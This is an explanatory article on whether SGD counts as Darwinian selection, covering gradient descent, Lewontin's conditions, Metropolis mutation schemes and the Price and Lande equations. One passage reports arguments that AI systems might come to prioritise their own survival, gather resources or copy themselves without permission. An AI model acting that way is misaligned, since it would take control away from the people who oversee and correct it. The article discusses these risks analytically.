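# Whether stochastic gradient descent is a form of Darwinian selection

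## What are stochastic gradient descent and Darwinian selection?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks, the computer models behind chatbots and most other recent AI. It improves a network through many small numerical adjustments, each based on a random sample of examples. Darwinian selection is the process by which a population changes over generations because some members leave more offspring than others and offspring resemble their parents. Both processes can produce intricate things that nobody designed in advance, and people who write about AI often call training a form of evolution. Some also expect AI to acquire the selfishness and drive to survive that evolved in animals. How reasonable this expectation is depends partly on how literally the comparison can be taken.

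### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The output depends on the network's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training can change. One large network, the language model Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026).

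Training also needs a measure of failure, called the loss. It is a single number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. The designers choose its formula. Freiberger (2024), in *Maths in a minute*, compares the loss to the height of the ground in a hilly landscape, where each setting of the parameters is a place to stand and the aim is to reach a deep valley. The landscape as a whole is unknown, but calculus gives the slope at the current position. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. To lower the loss, training moves every parameter a little way against its slope.

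Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, write the rule as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, gₜ for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far each step goes. "Stochastic" means random. Working out the gradient over the entire training set would take far too long, so at each step the program picks a random handful of examples, a minibatch, and uses the average gradient over those.

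A step can be computed by hand when the model has only one parameter. Take a model that predicts wx for an input x, where w is the parameter, and let the loss on a data point (x, y) be the squared error, (wx − y)². The slope of this loss with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). Suppose the training data are two points, (1, 3) and (1, 1). No value of w fits both, and w = 2 gives the lowest average loss.

Training starts at w = 1. For the point (1, 3), the model predicts 1, which is 2 too low, and the gradient is 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4. For (1, 1), the prediction is correct and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is −2, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the full-data step takes w from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2. With a minibatch of one point, the new value of w depends on which point is drawn.

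| Examples used for the step | Gradient at w = 1 | New w | Average loss on both points after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both points | −2 | 1.2 | 1.64 |
| (1, 3) alone | −4 | 1.4 | 1.36 |
| (1, 1) alone | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The average loss before the step was 2, so the luckier draw makes more progress than the full data would, and the unlucky one makes none. Over many draws the one-point gradient averages −2, the same as the full-data gradient, though no single draw gives that value. This scatter is called minibatch noise, and it persists even at the bottom of the valley, where w = 2. The two gradients there are −2 and +2, which cancel when both points are in the batch, but a one-point step still moves w to 2.2 or 1.8.

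Larger batches give less noisy estimates of the gradient. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, provided the examples are drawn independently. In the example above, the variance at w = 1 is 4 for a batch of one, 2 for a batch of two, and 0.04 for a batch of a hundred. The paper's experiments on language models used batches of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Freiberger points out that some noise can be useful, because a random step may carry the network out of a shallow dip where a more accurate method would stay stuck.

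People seldom train large models with SGD in this bare form. Khona and colleagues report that variants of Adam are the most common choice for the main training phase of language models. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to adjust the step for each parameter separately. Kimi K3 was trained with a version of Muon, a newer method that treats a whole grid of parameters together. Marek and colleagues found that plain SGD can still train language models stably when the batches are small, in work covering models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. People often use "SGD" loosely for the whole family of methods. This makes little difference to most comparisons with evolution, since every method in the family computes gradients from minibatches and uses them to revise one set of parameters.

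### Darwinian selection

Selection happens to populations. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this is perhaps the most cited summary of the theory:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
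3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

A population of 50 green beetles and 50 brown ones can illustrate Darwinian selection. For simplicity, each beetle breeds alone, passes on its colour, and dies. A green beetle leaves two offspring and a brown beetle leaves one, perhaps because birds find the brown ones more easily. The next generation has 100 green beetles and 50 brown, raising the green share from half to two thirds. A generation later there are 200 green and 50 brown, and the green share is four fifths. The population became greener because green beetles left more offspring, even though no beetle changed colour.

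The effect disappears if any one of the conditions is missing. If all the beetles are green to begin with, there are no colour differences to select among. If beetles of both colours leave two offspring each, green stays at half. And if each offspring is equally likely to be either colour, regardless of its parent's colour, the 150 offspring split about evenly, so the green parents' advantage doesn't make green more common.

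In this story, there are 50 brown beetles in every generation, and no beetle starves. Lewontin says explicitly that natural selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Inheritance can work through genes, culture or any other mechanism, and the individuals need not be organisms. Lewontin describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on a population of loose RNA molecules, mixed with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced mutants, and the faster-copying mutants took over. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute.

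So we cannot rule out selection on AI just because AI is software. But the same reasoning does rule out selection in some cases. Lewontin considers the organic molecules that may have formed on the early Earth by ordinary chemical reactions, without any molecule serving as a template for another. They varied, and presumably some lasted longer than others, but none made copies, so Lewontin concludes that there was "no possibility of natural selection".

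New variation comes from mutation, which is blind, meaning that whether a change would help doesn't affect whether it occurs. Minibatch noise is random in a different way. In the worked example, at w = 1, one data point pushes w up and the other leaves it unchanged, so no minibatch can push it down. A random mutation of w, equally likely to go either way, would push it down half the time, and only selection afterwards could separate the helpful changes from the harmful ones.

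The three conditions are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry lists several counterexamples, including populations that meet the conditions but do not change, because selection keeps a mixture of types in stable proportions. Lewontin's later version requires heritable traits instead of heritable fitness (the beetles satisfy both versions). Papale has proposed conditions that leave out reproduction, though they still apply to a population. The entry also distinguishes two senses of "natural selection". The broad sense, which Lewontin uses, covers the whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance. In the narrow sense, the phrase means one part of that cycle, such as the statistical association between a trait and the number of offspring, which has its own term in some of the equations. A "selection term" in the mathematics of learning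 is therefore selection in the narrow sense at most.

The word "fitness" causes similar trouble. For biologists, it concerns offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry explains that many philosophers of biology treat it as a disposition, because defining it by the actual number of offspring would make "the fittest leave the most offspring" a tautology. On this view, a green beetle that fell into a pond before breeding was unlucky but as fit as the other green beetles.

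Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, compare nature with evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that search for a solution by breeding candidate solutions. They write that in nature, an observer works out fitness after the fact. In an evolutionary algorithm, fitness is a score that the designer defines in advance and that determines which candidates reproduce. One of their examples is an algorithm that evolves formulas to fit a set of data, where a formula's fitness is the inverse of its total error.

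Fitness in the designer's sense is very nearly the opposite of loss, so a low loss corresponds to high fitness. But a network with a low loss isn't necessarily fit in the biologist's sense. In Eiben and Smith's algorithm, a formula with a small error is more likely to become a parent, whereas in SGD a network gets no offspring for doing well on a minibatch. The next step overwrites its parameters with slightly different ones whether the network did well or badly.

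### Three claims about training and evolution

People who call training a form of evolution may mean that the two processes obey the same equations. This claim has sound mathematical support. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2020) analyses a procedure that randomly mutates one network's parameters and accepts or rejects each mutation by a probabilistic rule. It proves that the procedure matches a noisy form of gradient descent, though the match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts from the Price equation, an identity biologists use to describe how a population's average trait changes, and derives a general formula that covers both natural selection and SGD.

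But the same equation can describe two processes that have little else in common. Whitelam and colleagues obtained their result by rewriting a known link between two ways of simulating moving particles, and nobody takes that link as evidence that particles in a liquid reproduce.

A bolder claim is that SGD is an actual instance of Darwinian selection. Buckman, a machine-learning researcher, asserts that gradient descent is evolution. Equations alone cannot settle this, because the claim requires a training run to contain things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. The closest thing to a mathematical case is in Grimmer (2026). *Direct From Darwin* proves that adding a particular kind of random noise, which ordinary SGD lacks, makes SGD a faithful simulation of an evolving population. The population has to be asexual, and the fitness of its members must not depend on how common the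 other types are.

In Grimmer's construction, the parameters represent the average genotype of a lineage. An SGD run holds a single list of numbers, which a mathematician may choose to read as a summary of a population. Artificial-life programs such as Avida, by contrast, contain many digital organisms that compete for computing resources, and Grimmer counts them as genuine evolution inside a computer.

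Another claim is that dangers known from evolution apply to AI. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, opens with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that if the most capable AIs are not programmed correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Dan Hendrycks has since used Lewontin's conditions to argue that competition will make AI systems selfish. His argument is about a population of whole AI systems competing in an economy, so it could be sound even if nothing Darwinian happens during training. Boudry and Friederich reply that he conflates different definitions of natural selection.

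Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A farmer who lets only the calmest bulls breed is practising selection in Lewontin's full sense, and the result is calm bulls. So even a proof that SGD is selection would not show that it produces ruthless networks. Conversely, training might share some of evolution's hazards even if it involves nothing like reproduction, because both push hard towards a narrow measure of success.

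If optimisation itself creates the danger, a single network that one laboratory trains once and never copies could already pose it, and the remedy has to involve the training. If the danger requires copying and competition, that network does not pose it, and the things to watch are which systems people keep and copy, and whether any system can copy itself without permission. Boudry and Friederich also discuss a separate argument, instrumental convergence, which does not depend on evolution and so would remain a concern even if SGD were not Darwinian. Staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI might pursue them whatever its origins.

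## When does random mutation with selection follow the gradient?

Because mutation is blind, any downhill tendency in a scheme of random mutation and selection must come from selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* shows that in perhaps the simplest such scheme, this tendency is proportional to the gradient when the mutations are small enough.

### The procedure

The scheme trains a single network by repeating three steps:

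1. Mutate every parameter at once, by adding to each one its own random number. The numbers come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so σ is the typical size of a mutation.
2. Compute the loss of the mutated network and subtract the loss of the original. Call the difference ΔU.
3. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)). Otherwise go back to the original.

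Under the formula in step 3, a mutation always survives if it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. A harmful mutation sometimes survives, and β sets how often. With β = 10, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.01 has a 90% chance of surviving, and one that raises it by 0.5 has a chance of less than 1%. With β = 0, every mutation survives and the parameters change at random. As β approaches infinity, the chance that any harmful mutation survives approaches zero.

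This is the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists have used since the 1950s to simulate molecules. In physics, β is the reciprocal of temperature, and particles move to positions of higher energy more often when they are hot. A neural network has no temperature in this sense, so the programmer chooses β. Grimmer objects that such a rule comes from statistical physics rather than population genetics, though the mathematics is sound either way.

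### Why the average step follows the slope

Suppose there is a single parameter, and g is the slope of the loss at its current value. A small mutation ε changes the loss by about gε. If gε is negative or zero, the mutation always survives. If gε is positive, it survives with probability e^(−βgε). For small mutations this is close to 1 − βgε, so the chance of rejection is about βgε, which grows with the steepness of the slope and the size of the mutation.

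Without any rejections, the average step would be zero, because mutations to the left and to the right cancel. Rejection removes some of the uphill ones. An uphill mutation would have moved the parameter by ε, and it fails with probability βgε, so on average rejection takes away βgε². The average of ε² is σ², and only half of all mutations are uphill, which leaves an average step of

−(βσ²/2) × g

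This matches a gradient-descent step with learning rate η = βσ²/2.

This also works for a whole network, although selection keeps or rejects the changes to all the parameters together, so a good change to one parameter can be lost because of a bad change to another. The parameters mutate independently, so whichever way one parameter moves, the changes to the others are as likely to help as to hurt. Their effects on its average step cancel, leaving only the effect of its own slope. By the same calculation, if the programmer gives each parameter its own mutation size, each one gets its own learning rate.

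The individual steps remain random. Nearly all small mutations survive, so each step scatters each parameter with a variance of about σ². Putting the two parts together gives

dxᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂xᵢ + ξᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ is one of the parameters, t counts the steps, ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the loss U with respect to xᵢ, and ξᵢ is white noise with variance σ², meaning that the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise at any other. Whitelam, Selin, Park and Tamblyn derive the equation more formally. They write down how the probability of each parameter setting changes from step to step, and keep only the terms up to second order in the mutation size. The derivation does not depend on how the network is wired.

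### A worked example

In an example with one parameter x and the loss x²/2, the slope at x is x, and the lowest point is at zero. The search starts at x = 1 with σ = 0.01 and β = 10, so the learning rate is 10 × 0.01² / 2 = 0.0005.

At the start, a mutation down to 0.99 always survives, while a mutation up to 1.01 raises the loss by 0.01005 and survives 90.4% of the time. If these were the only two possible mutations, and equally likely, the average step would be (−0.01 + 0.904 × 0.01)/2, or about −0.0005. That is a twentieth of the size of a typical mutation, too small to detect in a single step.

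It adds up, though. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0005 multiplies x by 0.9995 at each step, and after 1,000 steps it arrives at about 0.61. The equation predicts the same average for the mutation procedure, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 between runs. One run might easily finish at 0.4 and another at 0.8. (The actual procedure should average closer to 0.62, because 1 − βgε slightly overstates the chance of rejection.)

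A higher β, meaning stricter selection, reduces this scatter, but smaller mutations would not. With σ = 0.001, a run needs 100 times as many steps to travel the same distance, and the scatter at the end is again 0.25. The scatter also raises the average loss, because runs that lag behind raise it more than runs that get ahead lower it. After 1,000 steps, the average loss across runs is about 0.22, while gradient descent reaches 0.18.

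This example is also unusually favorable to the theory because the slope is proportional to x, so the average slope across the scattered runs equals the slope at their average position. On a landscape whose curvature varies, the two differ, and the average run follows the gradient-descent path closely only while the runs stay near one another.

If the procedure runs long enough, the average goes to zero, but individual runs keep moving around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.32. In general, a setting with loss U occurs with frequency proportional to e^(−βU), which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. So a run will in principle visit every part of the landscape, however bad, and escape any dip it falls into.

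### Accepting no harmful mutations

When β is infinite, only mutations that do not raise the loss survive. This is the more natural version for training, but the calculation above doesn't cover it because βgε is no longer small.

The result can still be worked out for one parameter. Half of the mutations are downhill, and these cover an average distance of 0.8σ. The other half fail, so the parameter stays where it is. The average step is therefore 0.4σ downhill (the exact factor is 1/√(2π)), and the steepness of the slope has dropped out. This makes sense, since the rule now takes account only of whether the loss went up, and ignores by how much. For a whole network, the equation is

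dxᵢ/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) × (1/|∇U|) × ∂U/∂xᵢ + ηᵢ(t)

where |∇U| is the length of the gradient, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes, and ηᵢ is white noise with variance σ²/2. Dividing the gradient by its own length leaves its direction unchanged and makes every step equally long. This is normalised gradient descent, a relative of the "clipped" gradient descent that engineers use to prevent huge steps on steep ground.

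In the worked example, x now falls by an average of 0.004 per step, whether it is at 1 or at 0.1, and gets close to zero after about 250 steps. Smaller mutations do reduce the scatter in this version. But a network in a shallow dip can escape only through a single mutation large enough to jump across the rim, so it may never reach the lowest valley.

The approximation fails near the bottom. At x = 0.01, a mutation of −0.03 starts off downhill but lands at −0.02, where the loss is higher than before. The slope at the starting point no longer predicts the mutation's effect on the loss. According to Whitelam (2026), *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, avoiding this requires the length of the gradient to be much larger than the mutation size multiplied by the greatest curvature of the landscape. The curvature of x²/2 is 1 everywhere, so here x must be much larger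 than 0.01.

### An older result about particles

The mathematics comes from physics. A Langevin equation combines a pull down a slope with white noise, and it describes, for example, a tiny particle that sinks through a liquid while molecules jostle it. In papers from 1991 and 1992, Kikuchi and coworkers showed that the Metropolis algorithm reproduces this motion when its trial moves are small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* builds on that result. To apply it to a neural network, one treats the list of parameters as the position of a single particle, in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the loss as the particle's energy.

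Two electrical engineers, Gelfand and Mitter, had proved a similar theorem slightly earlier. In *On Sampling Methods and Annealing Algorithms* (1990), they considered a version of the Metropolis algorithm that mutates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. They showed that as the mutations shrink, the algorithm's entire random path approaches that of a Langevin equation, provided the slope is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly. They wanted to find the lowest point of a complicated function. In *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd* (1990), they rewrote a version of the algorithm as a gradient-descent update with two sources of error, and used this to prove that it finds the global minimum if the temperature falls slowly enough.

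Gelfand and Mitter also analysed the heat bath acceptance rule, which keeps a mutation with probability 1/(1 + e^(βΔU)). On average, it rejects half of the mutations that leave the loss unchanged, and it often rejects helpful ones too. In the limit, this rule leads to the same Langevin equation at half the speed. The table compares the three rules at the start of the worked example, where x = 1 and σ = 0.01.

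| Acceptance rule | Chance of keeping x = 0.99 | Chance of keeping x = 1.01 | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis, β = 10 | 100% | 90% | −0.0005 |
| Heat bath, β = 10 | 52% | 47% | −0.00025 |
| Keep only if the loss does not rise | 100% | 0% | −0.004 |

These rules treat mutations very differently, but each produces some form of gradient descent. So a process that follows the gradient on average might be selecting mutations by any of these rules, or it might be computing slopes directly, as SGD does, without testing and rejecting trial changes.

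### What the simulations found

The theorem does not establish how small the mutations have to be in practice. Whitelam, Selin, Park and Tamblyn tested this by training the same networks by mutation and by gradient descent, then comparing the parameters one by one. In the first test, a network with 90 parameters learned to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, and only mutations that did not raise the loss survived. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. The average loss also matched the loss under gradient descent.

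The mutations in this test were tiny, about 2.5 millionths in size. Each run needed ten million of them to get as far as a million steps of gradient descent, so averaging 1,000 runs took ten billion trial mutations. The test is good evidence that the equation is right. Its mutations were small to make the comparison precise, which would make it a very inefficient way to train a network with 90 parameters. Larger mutations can train a network faster.

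The second test used a deeper network, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Averaging just 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent, parameter by parameter.

A third test allowed some harmful mutations, with β = 1,000, in a network with a single hidden layer of 256 nodes. The noise was so large that single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path. Only the average of 1,000 runs matched it, and even that differed during the rapid improvement at the start. Smaller mutations reduced this difference. The paper concludes that where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will perform equally well on new data. That seems fair for runs with little noise, but it goes too far for runs like these, because the network that matches gradient descent is an average that no single run produced.

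The deep network failed to follow gradient descent when each mutation was a thousand times larger than in the main test, so that one mutation corresponded to a hundred gradient steps instead of a tenth of one. Huge mutations achieve nothing, but in a middle range, where mutations are too large to imitate gradient descent, a network still improves by a route that gradient descent would not take.

Gradient descent can also fail where random mutation with selection succeeds. In *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022) trained a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The gradient was nearly zero in some regions and enormous in others. Gradient descent and Adam both failed at every learning rate tried, while random mutation with a gradually shrinking mutation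 size reached 99.8% accuracy. Gradient descent barely moves where the gradient is nearly zero, but almost every mutation survives there, so the network drifts until it reaches a steeper region.

On the full ten-digit task, where the gradient was well behaved, Whitelam and colleagues trained a 13,002-parameter network to about 95% accuracy by mutation and about 96% by gradient descent, which learned faster. Mutation worked only within a narrow range of step sizes, so someone who tried a single size might have concluded that it didn't work at all. Finding a downhill direction also takes more computation in larger networks, by an amount that depends on the shape of the loss landscape.

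### Where minibatches come in

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, so the same network always gets the same score. SGD violates this assumption because each minibatch gives a different loss. The theorem therefore connects mutation to gradient descent on the full training data with artificial noise added, and does not directly cover SGD.

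Mutation noise is equally strong in every direction, and its strength doesn't depend on how much the training examples' gradients differ. Minibatch noise comes from those differences, so it would disappear if every example gave the same gradient.

Mutation can be combined with minibatches by scoring the original and the mutated network on the same minibatch. When Whitelam and colleagues did this on the ten-digit task, with 2,000 images at a time and an adaptive form of the algorithm, the network learned faster than with all 60,000 images but finished with a slightly higher loss and slightly more errors. They suspect that the two sources of randomness interfere with each other, but did not test this.

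### A population of one

The 1,000 runs in the simulations are independent repeats, used only to compute an average. They don't compete, exchange parameters or replace one another, so they aren't a population under selection. Each run follows the noisy equation by itself, and Whitelam, Selin, Park and Tamblyn state that "a population of individuals is not required". Selection happens between a network and a mutated copy of itself, and the program then deletes one of the two.

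The claim also does not cover all of neuroevolution, a term that usually includes populations of networks that exchange information and methods that mutate the wiring of a network as well as its parameters. The paper says that these more complicated schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent, but it suggests that adding the acceptance rule to such a scheme would make it approximate gradient descent in addition to whatever else it does.

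Independent runs vary, so if their average loss equals that of gradient descent, some runs must have a lower loss than gradient descent at any given moment. A program that treated the runs as a real population could take advantage of this by regularly replacing the worst runs with copies of the best. The runs would then no longer be independent, so the theorem would not apply to them as a group.

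Mutation with selection can still match gradient descent when there is a limited form of competition. Whitelam analyses a scheme in which one parent produces several mutated offspring at once, and the best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better. For small mutations, this is again normalised gradient descent with noise, although the noise is no longer equally strong in every direction. With a single offspring, it reduces to the 2021 result. Adding offspring increases the progress made per generation, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Choosing the best of 100 moves the parameters only about six times as far per generation as testing one, and requires 100 evaluations of the loss.

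In a simulation with five offspring per generation and a network of 241 parameters, the average loss over 480 runs followed normalised gradient descent until the slope became too small relative to the mutations. So mutation with selection can follow the gradient even when siblings compete for survival. But only one network survives each generation, and it produces all the offspring in the next.

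## Do the equations of biological evolution already contain gradient ascent?

The acceptance rules above come from physics and engineering. Biologists have their own equations for how a population's average traits change, and these equations partly describe a step up a slope. It is ascent rather than descent because selection favours higher fitness, while training lowers a loss.

### The Price equation

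George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, published his equation in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, such as body length, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if parents with larger values of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(wΔz), averages the differences in the trait between parents and their own offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

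Suppose a population contains three types in equal numbers and all offspring are exact copies of their parents, so the transmission term is zero.

| Trait | Share of parents | Offspring per parent | Relative fitness | Share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

The average trait rises from 2 to 2.33. Price showed that the selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. The variance here is 2/3, because the squared distances from the average are 1, 0 and 1. Relative fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of the trait, so the product is 1/3, which is the shift in the average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sees Darwin's basic argument in this product, because selection needs variation in a trait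 and that variation has to be correlated with fitness.

A gradient step is a learning rate multiplied by a slope, so the variance plays the role of the learning rate. If the three types had traits 0, 2 and 4 and the slope stayed the same, the variance would be four times as large and the average would move four times as far. If every individual had trait 2, the average would not move, however steep the slope.

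Unlike a learning rate fixed by a programmer, the variance changes as selection proceeds. In the next generation it falls to 0.56, and the average trait rises by only 0.24. Eventually almost every individual has trait 3 and the change stops, even if an individual with trait 4 would do better, because without mutation the population can't leave the range it started with. Gradient ascent would continue past 3 for as long as fitness kept increasing.

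The slope in the Price equation is also not quite a gradient, because it summarises the whole population instead of one point. Suppose parents with traits 1, 2 and 3 leave 1, 4 and 9 offspring, the square of each trait. The best-fitting line for relative fitness has a slope of 0.86. If the traits are 1.9, 2 and 2.1 and the same rule applies, the slope is 0.998. The gradient of log fitness at 2 is exactly 1, and the fitted slope approaches it as the traits get closer to 2. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, a critique from 2020, objects that this use of regression treats every relationship as a straight line even when it is curved. Gardner answers that the product of slope and variance gives the selection term correctly however badly the line fits, which is true for a single generation.

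Only the selection term describes gradient ascent. If the offspring of the trait-3 parents had an average trait of 2.8, the transmission term would be −0.1 and the total rise would shrink to 0.23. A larger loss in transmission could cancel the rise. R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance, also covers only the change due to natural selection. Price complained, in a passage that *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) quotes, that everyone took Fisher to mean the total change.

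### Lande's equation

The biologist Russell Lande put the selection term into a form that an engineer would recognise at once, in papers from 1976 and 1979:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of average traits, W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to those average traits. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. The equation assumes traits follow a bell curve. Grimmer calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

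Suppose a single trait has an average of 10 in the population and a variance of 1, all of it heritable, and fitness is e^(−z²/18), so the best value is zero. The gradient of log average fitness is −1. Multiplying it by the variance gives a step of −1, so the average moves from 10 to 9. For an individual with trait 10, the slope of log fitness is slightly steeper, at −1.11. The two differ because the population covers a range of trait values, and averaging fitness over that range smooths out bumps much narrower than the population's spread. Selection also cuts the variance from 1 to 0.9, so the next step will be shorter unless mutation restores the lost variance.

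With several traits, the population may not move in the direction of steepest ascent. Suppose leg length and head width each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and selection favours longer legs but does not act directly on head width. If the gradient for legs is 1, legs lengthen by 1 and heads widen by 0.5, because long-legged parents tend to have wide heads. Plain SGD instead multiplies every slope by the same learning rate. Some other training methods stretch and turn the step as the covariance matrix G does, and engineers choose the stretching to speed up training.

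### Force, metric, bias and noise

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, generalises this pattern in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is a slope that points towards better performance. The metric M is a table of numbers that rescales the step in each direction, as G does. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. Frank fits many methods into this form, including the following.

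| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness against traits | Variances and covariances of the traits | Differences between parents and offspring | Chance |
| SGD | Gradient | Learning rate, equal in all directions | None | Minibatch sampling |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Adam | Gradient | Separate rate for each parameter, from past squared gradients | Momentum from past gradients | Minibatch sampling |

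Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it takes long steps where the function is nearly straight and short ones where it bends sharply. With momentum, each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.

Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, fits the law too. Suppose a bag holds four balls, of which one, two or three are red, with equal probability. Someone draws a ball and it is red. The chance of that was 1/4, 2/4 or 3/4, depending on the bag's contents, so the three possibilities now have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected number of red balls in the original bag rises from 2 to 2.33. There is only one bag and nothing in it has reproduced, yet these are the same numbers as in the first table, with probabilities in place of population shares and the chance of drawing red in place of fitness.

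SGD has one list of parameters rather than a population, so Frank lets the population narrow to a point. The fitted slope then becomes a gradient, as in the example with 1.9, 2 and 2.1. But the variance also shrinks to zero, and with fitness unchanged the step shrinks with it. Frank avoids this by replacing the variance with another metric, on the grounds that a covariance matrix "is just a metric matrix". The algebra is sound, but it means that M stands for the actual spread of a population in one row of the table and for a number that a programmer picked in another. Frank acknowledges that natural processes set the metric in biology, while designers choose it in algorithms.

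Frank also suggests that a noisy SGD run behaves somewhat like a population, because its parameters wander across a region over time and the points they visit form a cloud. The run does produce such a cloud, but it occupies the points one at a time, and no point leaves more successors than another.

Frank first describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", but by the end of the paper describes the methods as "different implementations of the same underlying process". The derivation supports the first, more modest description. Grimmer objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts an algorithm's parts into categories without showing what kind of reproduction, mortality or fitness landscape would make a population behave like the algorithm. It also can't show whether any population could behave that way. Adam, for example, fits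 the law easily, but according to Grimmer's analysis no population evolves as Adam does.

### Following one lineage

Grimmer works in the opposite direction, from a population to an algorithm. Each individual has a genotype made of continuous numbers, like the parameters of a network, and reproduces asexually. Its offspring differ from it by random mutations with variance μ². Fitness depends on the genotype and the environment, but not on the rest of the population. If log fitness is defined as minus the loss, a genotype whose loss is lower by 1 leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring.

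Without sex, the descendants of one group never mix their genes with another's. It is therefore possible to divide the population into groups in any way at all, follow each one separately, and add them up at the end, with more weight on the groups that multiplied most. Grimmer follows a group whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with average θ and variance V. Two things happen to it in each generation:

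- Selection moves the average uphill by V times the gradient of log fitness.
- Mutation widens the group, so its variance grows from V to V + μ².

If this continued, the group would soon be too wide for a single gradient to describe the ground beneath it. So after each generation Grimmer divides the group into narrower ones and picks one at random to follow. The average of the chosen group usually differs from the average of the whole, and this random shift is the noise. Its variance, W, has to equal the variance that the narrowing removed:

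W = μ²I − (V_next − V_now)

The symbol I indicates that mutation is equally strong in every direction. Biologists know this kind of random change as genetic drift.

Suppose V is 0.04 and μ² is 0.01, so mutation raises the group's variance to 0.05. To keep V at 0.04, the modeller reduces the variance by 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Lowering V to 0.03 requires twice the noise variance. Raising V to 0.05 requires no narrowing or noise. V can't reach 0.06 in one generation because mutation doesn't supply enough variation.

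Since V multiplies the gradient, it is the learning rate, and the complete rule is

θ_next = θ_now − V × (gradient of the loss) + noise

which is SGD with added noise. Minibatches have a place in it as well. Each generation faces its own sample of training examples, as successive generations of birds might face different predators.

Grimmer counts this as a faithful simulation of evolution because many such runs, weighted by the fitness each lineage has accumulated, add up to the evolution of the whole population. That holds for any schedule of widths that obeys the noise relation, apart from the error in treating each group as a bell curve. Each group has to be narrow compared with the curvature of the landscape to keep that error small.

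Whether a run climbs the gradient depends partly on how the modeller divides the population, since the modeller is free to choose the widths. A modeller could follow a single individual at every step, so that V is always zero. The gradient term then vanishes, and each run is a random walk. All the selection appears in the final weights, because lineages that happened to wander uphill have multiplied enormously.

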